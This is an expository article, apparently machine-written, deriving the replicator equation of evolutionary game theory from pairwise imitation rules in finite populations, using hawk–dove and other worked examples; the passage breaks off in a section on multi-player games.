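# Deriving the replicator equation from pairwise imitation in finite populations, and when the derivation holds

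## What does the replicator equation say, and what has to be derived?

The replicator equation is a differential equation for how the shares of competing strategies in a population change over time. It is the central equation of evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations of players who follow simple habits rather than reasoning out the best move. Under the equation, a strategy's share grows at a per-capita rate equal to the strategy's expected payoff minus the population's average payoff. Biologists wrote it down for animals whose offspring inherit their behaviour. Economists, physicists and social scientists have since applied it to people who pick up strategies by watching each other. Because imitation is a different process from inheritance, the equation for imitators has to be derived from a random process in which one player compares payoffs with another and sometimes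 switches strategy.

### The game and the equation

Two players each choose strategy A or B. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their opponent's, not on who is counted as the first player. Four payoffs, which form the payoff matrix, therefore describe the game completely. An A-player earns a against another A-player and b against a B-player; a B-player earns c against an A-player and d against another B-player.

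The hawk–dove game is a good running example. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to describe animal conflicts (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009, *Evolutionary game theory*).

| | meets a hawk (A) | meets a dove (B) |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk (A) earns | a = −2 | b = 2 |
| a dove (B) earns | c = 0 | d = 1 |

These numbers can describe two animals contesting a resource worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way, so a hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. Two doves share it. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 6, while the other wins 2. Each hawk is equally likely to win or lose, so it earns −2 on average.

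Now let a fraction x of a population play hawk and the rest play dove. The number x is the population state. Suppose also that the population is well-mixed, so that every player is equally likely to meet, and to observe, every other. A player then meets a hawk with probability x and a dove with probability 1 − x, which fixes the expected payoff of each strategy, the average it would earn against the whole current population:

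π_A = ax + b(1 − x) = 2 − 4x

π_B = cx + d(1 − x) = 1 − x

The population's average payoff π̄ weights these two by how many players use each, so π̄ = xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B, which comes to 1 − 3x² here. The replicator equation for the hawks' share is

dx/dt = x(π_A − π̄).

The x in front is there because hawks come from hawks, by birth or by example: a strategy that few players use spreads slowly however well it pays. The bracket is the hawks' advantage over the average. Since the average already contains the hawks' own earnings, that advantage equals (1 − x)(π_A − π_B), and a more convenient form follows:

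dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

With 20% hawks, for instance, hawks earn 1.2, doves earn 0.8 and the average is 0.88, so the hawk share rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 per unit of time.

The population state stops moving where the right-hand side is zero, which happens at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 1/3. At the first two, the population holds only one strategy, so nobody is left to spread the other. At x = 1/3 both strategies survive and both earn 2/3. This mix is stable because the gap 1 − 3x is positive below one third, where the hawk share rises, and negative above it, where the share falls. The two pure states are unstable because a few hawks among doves multiply, as do a few doves among hawks. Starting from 1%, the hawk share takes about 6.6 units of time to reach 30%. The stable mix earns 2/3 per player, less than the 1 per player that an all-dove population earns, because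 the equation depends on the payoff difference between strategies and not on the total payoff.

Other payoffs give other pictures. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort two-strategy games into four cases. If A earns more than B against either opponent, A takes over (and B does in the mirror case). If each strategy does best against its own kind (a > c and d > b), both pure states are stable and the starting point decides. If each does best against the other kind (a < c and b > d), the two coexist at

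x = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d),

which for hawks and doves is (−1)/(−3) = 1/3. In the remaining case, a = c and b = d, every mix is a rest point.

For n strategies, write x_k for the share of strategy k and a_kj for what a k-player earns against a j-player. The expected payoff is π_k = a_k1 x_1 + … + a_kn x_n, and the equation keeps its form:

dx_k/dt = x_k(π_k − π̄), for k = 1, …, n.

At a rest point, all strategies still in use earn the same payoff. Roca and colleagues note that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by switching alone. An unstable rest point need not be one. For example, an all-dove population is at rest, but a single player who switched to hawk would double its payoff. With two strategies, the state can only move along a line towards a rest point, but Traulsen and Hauert note that with more strategies it can move in closed loops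 or behave chaotically.

Adding 5 to every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because the average payoff also rises by 5. Changing the units of payoff changes only the speed. For example, if every payoff is divided by 3, the population passes through the same states at a third of the speed. Derivations from imitation generally yield the replicator equation with a constant factor in front, which also affects only the speed.

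### From reproduction to copying

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the equation to game theory. Maynard Smith and Price had defined an evolutionarily stable state as one in which any small group of deviants earns less than everybody else. That definition compares payoffs but doesn't describe how a population changes over time, so it left open whether a population pushed off such a state would return. Taylor and Jonker used the replicator equation to describe that change and proved that, outside some degenerate cases, the population does return.

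Their law comes from reproduction. Let m_k individuals use strategy k, all of them passing it on to their offspring, and let their number grow at rate r_k, so that dm_k/dt = r_k m_k. The total number m grows at the average rate r̄. The share of strategy k is m_k/m, and differentiating this quotient gives

dx_k/dt = x_k(r_k − r̄).

If a strategy's payoff is its growth rate, this is the replicator equation. The average payoff appears in it because a strategy can gain members and still lose share if the rest of the population grows faster. Starting again with 20 hawks growing at rate 1.2 and 80 doves growing at rate 0.8, there are 20.24 hawks and 80.64 doves after 0.01 units of time. The hawk share is now 0.2006, an increase of 0.0006, as expected at a speed of 0.064. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied systems of the same form in work on self-copying molecules before the origin of life,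 and several Soviet researchers did so independently, according to Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*.

Taylor and Jonker name two mechanisms that could make a fit strategy more common: offspring and imitation, in which individuals "tend to switch to strategies that are doing well". Their derivation covers only offspring. The physicist Dirk Helbing addressed the missing case in *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, where he grants that the equations for social behaviour agree with the biological ones but adds that they "cannot be substantiated in the same way".

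In a population of imitators, nobody is born. The number of players stays fixed, and a new hawk appears only when a dove switches. A payoff, which might be an amount of money, is no longer a growth rate, so a rule of behaviour has to turn payoff differences into switches. That rule could take many forms, but the replicator equation requires the speed of change to be proportional to the payoff gap. Roca and colleagues call this linearity the core of the definition of the replicator dynamics. They also list three other assumptions: an infinitely large population, payoffs averaged over random meetings, and no mutation. People who always copied anyone doing better, by however little, would violate the linearity requirement. They would switch as readily at 32% hawks, where hawks lead by 0.04, as at 1%, where hawks lead by 0.97.

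### The finite process

In a population of N players, i of whom are hawks, the fraction of hawks is x = i/N. Each update step of pairwise imitation starts by drawing a focal player at random, then a model player from the remaining N − 1. The focal player adopts the model player's strategy with a probability that depends on how their payoffs compare. The model player's strategy does not change.

Under the proportional imitation rule, the focal player copies a model player only if the model did better, with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by Δ, the largest possible gap between a hawk and a dove. In the example Δ = 3, the gap between a hawk that earned −2 against another hawk and a dove that earned 1 against another dove. (Two hawks can differ by 4, but a hawk copying a hawk changes nothing.) Dividing by Δ keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Alternatives include the smooth Fermi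 rule and the Moran process, which replaces copying with births and deaths. The payoffs compared can be expected payoffs or realised payoffs, which are what each player actually earned in one game against one random opponent. One unit of time is N update steps, so each player is the focal player once per unit on average.

Whatever the rule, one step can raise the number of hawks by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged. The probabilities of these outcomes depend only on the current number i, so the number of hawks is a Markov chain on the states 0, 1, 2, …, N. The probability of a step up from i is T⁺(i), and the probability of a step down is T⁻(i). These two functions determine how the process evolves, and the derivation consists of calculating them and letting N grow.

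The rest of the derivation relies mainly on two features of the chain, its expected change and its demographic noise. The expected change is the average movement of the population state in one step, given the present state. It equals (T⁺ − T⁻)/N, because gaining or losing one hawk moves x by 1/N. Demographic noise is the random movement around that average, which remains because the population is finite and each switch either happens or does not.

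Let 100 players, 20 of them hawks, compare expected payoffs under the proportional imitation rule. (Strictly, no player meets itself, which lifts the payoff gap here from 0.40 to 0.43; this correction vanishes as N grows, and the figures below leave it out.) Hawks are ahead, so no hawk switches and T⁻ = 0. For a step up, the focal player must be a dove, the model player a hawk, and the copying must succeed:

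T⁺ = 0.8 × (20/99) × (0.4/3) ≈ 0.0215.

One unit of time is 100 such steps. If the odds stay roughly constant over that time, the population gains 2.15 hawks on average, and the hawk share rises by about 0.0215. This is close to 0.0213, a third of the 0.064 that the replicator equation gave for this state. The factor of three is Δ. Individual populations vary around the average. About one in nine gains no hawks, and about one in fifteen gains five or more. The typical deviation is 1.45 hawks, or 0.0145 in the share, which is about two-thirds of the average gain.

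If the population is a hundred times larger, with 10,000 players and 2,000 hawks, the expected gain over one unit of time is 213 hawks, with a typical deviation of 14. The hawks' share is still expected to rise by 0.0213, but the deviation in the share is 0.0014, a tenth of what it was. The noise in the share shrinks as 1/√N while the expected change per unit of time stays the same, which is why a smooth differential equation can approximate a process that moves in random jumps. In this example, the noise affects only how many doves switch. When players compare realised payoffs, a hawk who has just lost a fight can also copy a dove who has just met another dove, so the number of hawks can fall as well as rise.

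No population size makes the chain and the equation agree in the long run. Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so the chain stays at 0 or N once it reaches either count; these counts are called absorbing. Under the replicator equation, hawks and doves coexist at x = 1/3 forever. In a finite population with purely imitative updating, one strategy must eventually take over, provided there is enough randomness to carry the count to 0 or N. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) makes this point for its own model. The illustration just given lacks that randomness, because it uses expected payoffs and nobody copies a worse performer, so the fraction x would hover near 1/3. A derivation can therefore establish only that the chain and the equation stay close for large N and over a limited time.

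### Who derived it

Helbing published the proportional imitation rule in 1992. His *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* derives the equations of game dynamics as a special case of a wider model in which people may also avoid or compromise with each other's behaviour. The economist Karl Schlag asked which rule an agent should want to use. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1994), he found that the best of all rules that raise expected payoffs in every setting is to copy better performers in proportion to how much better they did. The 1996 working paper found that the same rule is best for options with uncertain payoffs, and that the replicator dynamic approximates a large population in the short run. Schlag (1998), published under the same main title in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, also treats options with uncertain payoffs. According to *Evolutionary stability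 and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, Björnerstedt and Weibull's *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996) showed that a continuum of players who mimic better performers observed at random follows the replicator equation.

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) started from the finite chain and used a copying probability in which the selection strength w sets the weight of payoffs against chance. They recovered the replicator equation as N grew and the noise vanished in proportion to 1/√N. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) gave an elementary, admittedly non-rigorous proof for players who compare the payoffs of single games and copy only those who did better.

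## How does copying in proportion to the payoff gap produce the replicator equation?

The simplest derivation assumes that players compare expected payoffs. All hawks then have the same payoff, and so do all doves, so a single number, the gap π_A − π_B, settles every comparison between a hawk and a dove. Nobody can observe an expected payoff directly. Helbing's longer paper, *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* (1996), assumes that people know the expected success of their own strategy, at least approximately, from experience. (Players who see only the result of one game need a separate argument, because two hawks can then have different payoffs.)

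### The derivation for two strategies

As before, the number of hawks rises by one when a focal dove draws a hawk as its model player and copies it. There are N − i doves among the N players, and i hawks among the N − 1 others whom a dove could observe. Therefore

T⁺(i) = (N − i)/N × i/(N − 1) × max(π_A − π_B, 0)/Δ.

The expression max(z, 0) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It encodes the condition that a player copies only somebody who did better. For the number of hawks to fall, the focal player must be a hawk, the model player a dove, and the dove must be ahead:

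T⁻(i) = i/N × (N − i)/(N − 1) × max(π_B − π_A, 0)/Δ.

The fractions before the payoff term have the same product in both lines, i(N − i)/(N(N − 1)), so in any mix a hawk observing a dove is as likely as a dove observing a hawk. The direction of change therefore depends only on payoffs. In any given state, at most one of the two probabilities is above zero, since hawks and doves cannot both have the higher payoff.

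The next step is to subtract. Writing z for the gap π_A − π_B,

T⁺ − T⁻ = i(N − i)/(N(N − 1)) × [max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0)]/Δ.

The square bracket is simply z. If z is positive, the bracket is z − 0. If z is negative, it is 0 − (−z), which is again z, and if z is zero, both terms vanish. Helbing uses this identity to get from the proportional imitation rule to the equations of game dynamics. Its effect is to remove the condition "only if the model did better" from the result. Each probability on its own has a corner at the state where the payoffs are equal, because it is zero on one side and rises on the other. The two corners fit together, and the difference runs straight through zero:

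T⁺ − T⁻ = i(N − i)/(N(N − 1)) × (π_A − π_B)/Δ.

So players who never copy a worse performer produce the same expected change as players whose copying probability is linear in the payoff gap, even when the gap is negative.

The expected change in x over one step is (T⁺ − T⁻)/N, and a step lasts 1/N of a unit of time, so the expected change per unit of time is T⁺ − T⁻. The step length must shrink in proportion to 1/N for this rate to stay finite and nonzero as N grows. If the step length were fixed, the rate would fall to zero, and if it were 1/N², the rate would grow without limit. Fontanari, who uses the same step length, notes that the N focal players in one unit of time need not be N different people. In a large population, about 37% of players are never focal during a given unit, and others are focal two or three times.

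With x = i/N, the expected change per unit of time is

x(1 − x) × N/(N − 1) × (π_A − π_B)/Δ.

Now let N grow while x stays fixed. The factor N/(N − 1) goes to 1, and the payoffs approach ax + b(1 − x) and cx + d(1 − x). This gives the deterministic limit:

dx/dt = (1/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

This is the replicator equation with a constant in front. The factor x(1 − x) comes from who observes whom, and the factor (π_A − π_B) comes from the copying rule. The calculation shows only that the average movement out of each state approaches the right-hand side of the equation. A further theorem is needed to show that a whole random path stays close to the solution.

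### The path of the hawk share

For hawks and doves Δ = 3, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = (1/3) x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

In a population with 10% hawks, hawks earn 1.6 and doves 0.9, a gap of 0.7, so the hawk share rises at a rate of (1/3) × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.021 per unit of time. The exact finite-population value of T⁺ − T⁻ is 0.0223 for 100 players, 0.0211 for 1,000 and 0.0210 for 10,000. The error falls roughly tenfold each time the population grows tenfold.

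The equation also has an exact solution. Separating the variables gives the time that the share needs to get from x₀ to x, when both are below one third:

t = 3[F(x) − F(x₀)], where F(x) = ln x + ½ ln(1 − x) − (3/2) ln(1 − 3x).

The table below shows the path starting from 10% hawks. The last column gives the time the same path takes under the replicator equation without the factor 1/3.

| Hawk share x | Payoff gap 1 − 3x | Speed dx/dt | Time t | Time without the factor 1/3 |
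|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.0210 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0234 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0213 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0156 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0070 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 22.3 | 7.4 |

The share of hawks rises fastest at about 15%. Below that, doves rarely observe a hawk to copy. As the share rises further, the payoff gap shrinks, so a dove who observes a hawk is less and less likely to switch. Close to one third, the remaining distance falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 4.5 units of time, so the share approaches the stable mix without ever reaching it.

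### Any number of strategies

With n strategies the population state is a list of shares x_1, …, x_n, and a step can turn a player of any strategy j into a player of any other strategy k. In a large population the probability of that switch is

T_jk = x_j x_k × max(π_k − π_j, 0)/Δ,

where Δ now has to cover the largest gap between any two strategies. Strategy k gains players from every other strategy and loses players to every other strategy. Its net gain from strategy j alone is T_jk − T_kj, and the identity max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z reduces this to x_j x_k(π_k − π_j)/Δ, just as it did for hawks and doves. Adding up these net flows over all j gives

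dx_k/dt = (x_k/Δ) × [x_1(π_k − π_1) + … + x_n(π_k − π_n)].

In the bracket π_k appears n times with weights that add up to 1, which leaves π_k. The subtracted terms add up to x_1π_1 + … + x_nπ_n, which is the average payoff π̄. Therefore

dx_k/dt = (1/Δ) x_k(π_k − π̄).

The population's average payoff enters the replicator equation because each player compares payoffs with a randomly drawn player, whose expected payoff is the population average. No player knows this average or compares their own payoff with it.

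A third strategy in the hawk–dove game shows the flows at work. Suppose that some players fight when they already hold the resource and give way when they arrive second, and that each player is the holder half the time. Biologists call this strategy bourgeois. Averaging over the two roles, a bourgeois player earns −1 against a hawk, 1.5 against a dove and 1 against another bourgeois player. Against a bourgeois player, a hawk earns 0 and a dove earns 0.5. Let the population contain 20% hawks, 50% doves and 30% bourgeois players. The expected payoffs are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.85, and the average is 0.70. Before division by Δ, the net flows are

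- 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 from hawk to dove,
- 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.015 from hawk to bourgeois,
- 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.030 from dove to bourgeois.

Doves gain 0.005 from hawks and lose 0.030 to the third strategy, so their share falls at a rate of 0.025 even though they do better than hawks. The replicator equation gives the same rate, 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.70) = −0.025. Every player who leaves one strategy adopts another, so the three changes (−0.020, −0.025 and +0.045) add up to zero and the shares still add up to 1.

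*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) also writes pairwise proportional imitation as inflow minus outflow. There, imitation and competition between genotypes lead to the same equation only when the time step shrinks to zero. Here the time step is 1/N, so it shrinks to zero as N grows.

### Why the constant 1/Δ only rescales time

Measure time on a slower clock, s = t/Δ. One unit of s lasts Δ units of t, so the speed per unit of s is Δ times the speed per unit of t, and the constant cancels:

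dx/ds = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

This is why the last column of the table above is just the time column divided by three.

Δ can therefore be any number that keeps the copying probability at or below 1. If players compare expected payoffs, the gap between hawks and doves never exceeds 2 (it gets close to 2 when almost everybody is a hawk), so Δ = 2 would be enough. A value of 3 also covers players who compare single games. *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of an online textbook on agent-based models, divides by the difference between the highest and lowest entries in the payoff matrix, which is 4 for hawks and doves. According to the chapter, the speed factor does not change the orbits but has to be included when comparing the solution at a given time with a simulation after a given number of steps. For instance, getting from 10% to 30% hawks in a population of 1,000 takes about 11,700 steps on average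 with Δ = 3 and about 15,600 with Δ = 4.

Rescaling time can remove the constant only if the same constant multiplies every equation. The constants differ in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, where N citizens decide whether to commit a crime, M inspectors decide whether to inspect, and players copy only within their own group. Each step has one focal citizen and one focal inspector. One switch changes the citizens' share by 1/N but the inspectors' share by 1/M, so with a time step of 1/N the inspectors' equation has an extra factor of N/M. If there are ten citizens for each inspector, the inspectors respond ten times as fast to a given payoff advantage. Rescaling time changes both speeds by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For the same reason, the paper uses one common Δ for both groups.

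Recent applications tend to quote the one-population result in a single sentence. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses it to justify the replicator equation for political behaviour that spreads by imitation, and mentions that the constant rescales time. It adds that the proportional imitation rule "remains a modeling assumption", which the derivation cannot justify because it starts from that rule. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) lists the steps of pairwise imitation and calls them a Moran process with imitation. This label is loose, because the copying it describes leads to the replicator equation, whereas the birth-death Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation, whose leading factor depends on the population state.

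### A rule that sometimes copies worse players

In 2005 Traulsen and colleagues reached the same equation from a rule under which players can also copy somebody who did worse. The focal player adopts the model player's strategy with probability

p = 1/2 + (w/2) × (π_model − π_focal)/Δ,

where the selection strength w lies between 0 and 1. If the two payoffs are equal, the focal player tosses a coin. If the model player is ahead, the odds of copying are better than even, and if the model player is behind, they are worse than even but usually still above zero. At w = 1 only the largest possible gap makes copying certain or impossible. As w goes to 0, payoffs cease to matter.

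The resulting probabilities are

T⁺(i) = i/N × (N − i)/N × [1/2 + (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ]

T⁻(i) = i/N × (N − i)/N × [1/2 − (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ].

(The second draw is out of N rather than N − 1 because a player may draw itself, in which case nothing happens.) The halves cancel in the subtraction and the gap terms add up, so T⁺ − T⁻ = x(1 − x) × w(π_A − π_B)/Δ, and as N grows

dx/dt = (w/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

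At w = 1 this is exactly the equation for the proportional imitation rule. The probabilities behind it are very different, as the large-population values for hawks and doves show:

| Hawk share | T⁺, copying only better players | T⁻, copying only better players | T⁺, 2005 rule with w = 1 | T⁻, 2005 rule with w = 1 | T⁺ − T⁻ under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.0555 | 0.0345 | 0.021 |
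| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.152 | −0.064 |

At 10% hawks, the 2005 rule produces more than four times as many switches as the proportional imitation rule (0.09 per step against 0.021), but most of them cancel out. At one third hawks, where both strategies earn the same, switching stops under the proportional imitation rule because players copy only those who did better. Under the 2005 rule, two steps in nine still change the number of hawks, with increases and decreases equally likely. The size of the demographic noise depends on the sum T⁺ + T⁻, which is x(1 − x) under the 2005 rule whatever the payoffs, but shrinks with the payoff gap under the proportional imitation rule. The deterministic limit depends only on T⁺ − T⁻, so this noise does not appear in it. Under the 2005 rule, w therefore matters more in a finite population than in the equation. Lowering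 w from 1 to 0.1 makes the equation ten times slower, which rescaling time can undo, but in the finite population it makes the effect of payoffs a tenth as strong while the noise per step stays the same.

Fontanari objects that letting players copy worse performers is restrictive and unnecessary, since people who learn from others mostly imitate success. This is right as far as the limit goes, because the positive-part identity shows that the coin toss adds nothing to the expected change. The choice between the two rules therefore has to rest on how people actually copy. People do make mistakes, and a model of noisy copying must represent them, which favours the 2005 rule. Fontanari also grants that a realistic rule would relax the condition that only better performers attract imitators.

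Traulsen and colleagues proposed their rule because the Moran process requires perfect information about the whole population, whereas a comparison between two players is local. Their co-author Claussen later pointed out, in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008), that the payoffs being compared still come from play against the entire population, so the process remains global in that respect. The same is true of the proportional imitation rule whenever players compare expected payoffs.

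The 2005 rule extends to more strategies in the same way. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, sum the net flows over all pairs and obtain dx_k/dt = (w/Δ) x_k(π_k − π̄). They also consider a version in which the model player may switch too, adopting the focal player's strategy with probability 1 − p. That doubles both T⁺ and T⁻, so the hawk share follows the same process, including its noise, at twice the speed.

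### What the limit drops

Three things disappear as N goes to infinity. The least important is the factor N/(N − 1), which arises because the model player is drawn from the other N − 1 players. It is about 1.01 for 100 players and affects only the speed of the dynamics.

The correction for self-play matters more. A player does not meet itself, so in a population of N players with i hawks, each hawk faces i − 1 hawks and N − i doves, while each dove faces i hawks and N − i − 1 doves. The expected payoffs are

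π_A = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1)

π_B = [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1),

and with the hawk–dove payoffs the gap is

π_A − π_B = (N − 3i + 3)/(N − 1).

The 3 in the numerator moves the point where the payoff gap vanishes from i = N/3, as in the replicator equation, to i = N/3 + 1. The stable mix has one more hawk because hawks do worst against other hawks, and a hawk never plays against itself.

In a population of 100 with 34 hawks, the hawk share falls under the replicator equation because 0.34 is above one third. But each hawk faces 33 hawks and 66 doves and earns 66/99, while each dove faces 34 hawks and 65 doves and earns 65/99. Hawks earn more, so under the proportional imitation rule with expected payoffs their number can only rise. At 35 hawks, doves earn more, so the population ends up alternating between 34 and 35 hawks forever. A population of 99 stops changing once it has 34 hawks.

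For a general game, let g(x) be the payoff gap in an infinite population. The gap in a population of N is then

[N g(x) − (a − d)]/(N − 1).

The term a − d appears because players do not play themselves, so an A-player misses one encounter worth a and a B-player misses one worth d. The finite population therefore moves in the opposite direction from the one the replicator equation gives when g(x) has the same sign as a − d and |g(x)| < |a − d|/N. In the hawk–dove game, a − d is −3, so the direction reverses only for hawk shares between 1/3 and 1/3 + 1/N. If a = d, it never reverses.

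In other games the strip can cover every state. Suppose an A-player gives up 0.1 to reduce its opponent's payoff by 1, while a B-player does nothing. Biologists call the A-player's behaviour spite. The payoffs are a = −1.1, b = −0.1, c = −1 and d = 0. In an infinite population both types suffer the same harm on average, but only A-players lose the extra 0.1, so they are behind by 0.1 at every mix and the replicator equation drives them out. In a population of ten with one A-player, the A-player loses only 0.1, because it has no other A-player to meet. Each B-player meets it one time in nine and loses 0.111 on average. The A-player is therefore ahead by 0.011. This gap is the same however many A-players there are, so spite spreads from any starting point in a population of ten. The two strategies break even at 11 players, and in larger populations the direction of change agrees with the equation.

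Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, study a game with payoffs a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1, in which population size determines which strategy is more common. The replicator equation leads to a stable mix with two thirds A-players. With N players, the two strategies earn the same when the number of A-players is i = 2N/3 − 3, which is 5 out of 12 and exactly half of 18. With five players or fewer, A-players earn less than B-players in every possible mix. In the paper's model, players copy by the Fermi rule and occasionally switch at random, so neither strategy can die out for good. In the long run, B is more common in populations of up to 17 and A in populations of 19 or more, with a tie at 18, whatever the rate of random switching and however strongly payoffs influence copying. If players could also play against themselves,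 A would be more common at every population size, so the effect of population size comes entirely from players not playing against themselves.

The replicator equation also leaves out demographic noise. Traulsen and Hauert track the probability that the finite population is in each state and expand the change in that probability in powers of 1/N. The leading term contains T⁺ − T⁻ and becomes the replicator equation. The next term, smaller by a factor of N, contains T⁺ + T⁻ and spreads the probability over neighbouring states. Its effect on the share shrinks only as 1/√N, whereas the self-play correction shrinks as 1/N, so in large populations noise is by far the larger deviation from the equation. For 100 hawks and doves under the 2005 rule with w = 1, chance typically carries the number of hawks about 7 away from its resting point, while the self-play correction moves that point by 1. For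 10,000 players, chance typically carries the number about 70 away, and the correction is still one hawk.

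## Must players know average payoffs, or is one game enough?

Theorists usually justify comparing expected payoffs by assuming that individuals play much more often than they revise their strategies. Each player then meets a representative sample of opponents between revisions, so its average payoff is close to the expected payoff of its strategy. Roca and colleagues point out that this assumption fits slow genetic evolution better than social learning, where people may revise their strategies about as often as they play.

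Players would need many games to estimate average payoffs accurately. At 20% hawks, the average payoffs of hawks and doves differ by 0.4, but a hawk earns 2 in four games out of five and −2 in the fifth. The difference between a hawk's and a dove's payoff from one game therefore has a standard deviation of 1.65. If each player averages over 17 games, the typical error is as large as the gap itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the gap takes about 1,700 games each. The gap also shrinks to zero as the hawk share approaches one third, so no fixed number of games is enough at every hawk share. Under the proportional imitation rule, however, a single game per player gives the replicator equation.

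### Fontanari's proof

Fontanari lets every player draw one random opponent and play one game, which sets the player's own payoff but not the opponent's. The N players then divide into I_a hawks who met a hawk and earned a, I_b hawks who met a dove and earned b, J_c doves who met a hawk and earned c, and J_d doves who met a dove and earned d.

The proof follows one player and asks how likely it is to be a hawk after the next step. Ten separate events lead to that outcome:

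- The player was a hawk and somebody else was the focal player (one event).
- The player was a focal hawk and drew another hawk as its model (one event).
- The player was a focal hawk, drew a dove and stayed a hawk (four events, one for each combination of payoffs).
- The player was a focal dove, drew a hawk and copied it (four events, again one for each combination).

Write P for the probability that the player is a hawk and Q = 1 − P for the probability that it is a dove. Let P_α be the probability that it is a hawk whose game paid α, and Q_β the probability that it is a dove whose game paid β. Adding up the ten probabilities and subtracting P gives the change in one step:

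(1/N) × Σ [Q_β × I_α/(N − 1) × max(α − β, 0)/Δ − P_α × J_β/(N − 1) × max(β − α, 0)/Δ].

The sum runs over α = a, b and β = c, d. Nothing in the model distinguishes one player from another, so in a large population the law of large numbers lets P_α stand for I_α/N and Q_β for J_β/N. Both terms in the bracket now contain the product P_α Q_β. The identity max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z therefore applies to each of the four pairs of payoffs, just as it applied to the single pair π_A and π_B before. A step lasts 1/N, so

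dP/dt = (1/Δ) × Σ P_α Q_β (α − β).

It remains to average. The terms with α add up to Q × (P_a a + P_b b), and the terms with β add up to P × (Q_c c + Q_d d). Since (P_a a + P_b b)/P is the average payoff among hawks, which is π_A, and the same holds for doves, the result is

dP/dt = (1/Δ) P(1 − P)(π_A − π_B).

With P = x, this is the replicator equation, including the factor 1/Δ. No player knows an expected payoff, but averaging many comparisons of single results gives a comparison of average payoffs, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. *Mean Dynamics* does the same calculation for any number of strategies.

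### Hawks and doves after one game

In the hawk–dove game, a hawk and a dove can have four combinations of payoffs. The table shows how much each combination contributes to the growth of the hawk share when 20% of the players are hawks.

| Hawk earned | Dove earned | Probability of drawing this pair | Who may copy whom | Copying probability | Contribution at x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | x² × x(1 − x) | hawk copies dove | 2/3 | −0.0043 |
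| −2 | 1 | x² × (1 − x)² | hawk copies dove | 1 | −0.0256 |
| 2 | 0 | x(1 − x) × x(1 − x) | dove copies hawk | 2/3 | +0.0171 |
| 2 | 1 | x(1 − x) × (1 − x)² | dove copies hawk | 1/3 | +0.0341 |

The contributions add up to 0.0213, the same as with expected payoffs. For a general x, the last two rows give the inflow of new hawks and the first two rows the outflow:

T⁺ = x(1 − x)²(1 + x)/3

T⁻ = x²(1 − x)(3 − x)/3.

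Taking out the common factor x(1 − x)/3 leaves (1 − x²) − (3x − x²) for the difference. The squares cancel, so

T⁺ − T⁻ = (1/3) x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

The individual flows differ, however. At one third hawks, nobody switches if players compare expected payoffs. If they compare payoffs from a single game, T⁺ and T⁻ are both 0.066, so about 13 steps in 100 change the number of hawks. In a population of 100, chance typically moves that number about 5 away from its resting point. Given enough time, it can also move the number to 0 or N.

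The 2005 derivation assumed expected payoffs, but its rule, which lets players copy worse performers too, works equally well with payoffs from single games. The copying probability is linear in the payoff gap, so its average over all possible games equals the copying probability for expected payoffs. T⁺ and T⁻ therefore stay the same, as does the rest of the random process, including the noise.

### Games in larger groups

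The argument also holds when a strategy has more than two possible payoffs. Fontanari extends it to games among more than two players, in which each player draws a random group and earns a payoff that depends on how many others in the group use each strategy. The sums then run over more values of α and β, and the other steps stay the same.

For example, suppose that three people are stuck behind a snowdrift. Everyone gains 4 if at least one of them shovels, and those who shovel split a cost of 3. A shoveller earns 1, 2.5 or 3, depending on whether none, one or both of the others shovel. Someone who does not shovel earns 4 if anybody else does and 0 otherwise. If a share x of the population shovels, the expected payoffs are 1 + 3x − x² for shovellers and 8x − 4x² for the rest. The largest gap between a shoveller and a non-shoveller is 3, and the equation becomes

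dx/dt = (1/3) x(1 − x)(1 − 5x + 3x²),

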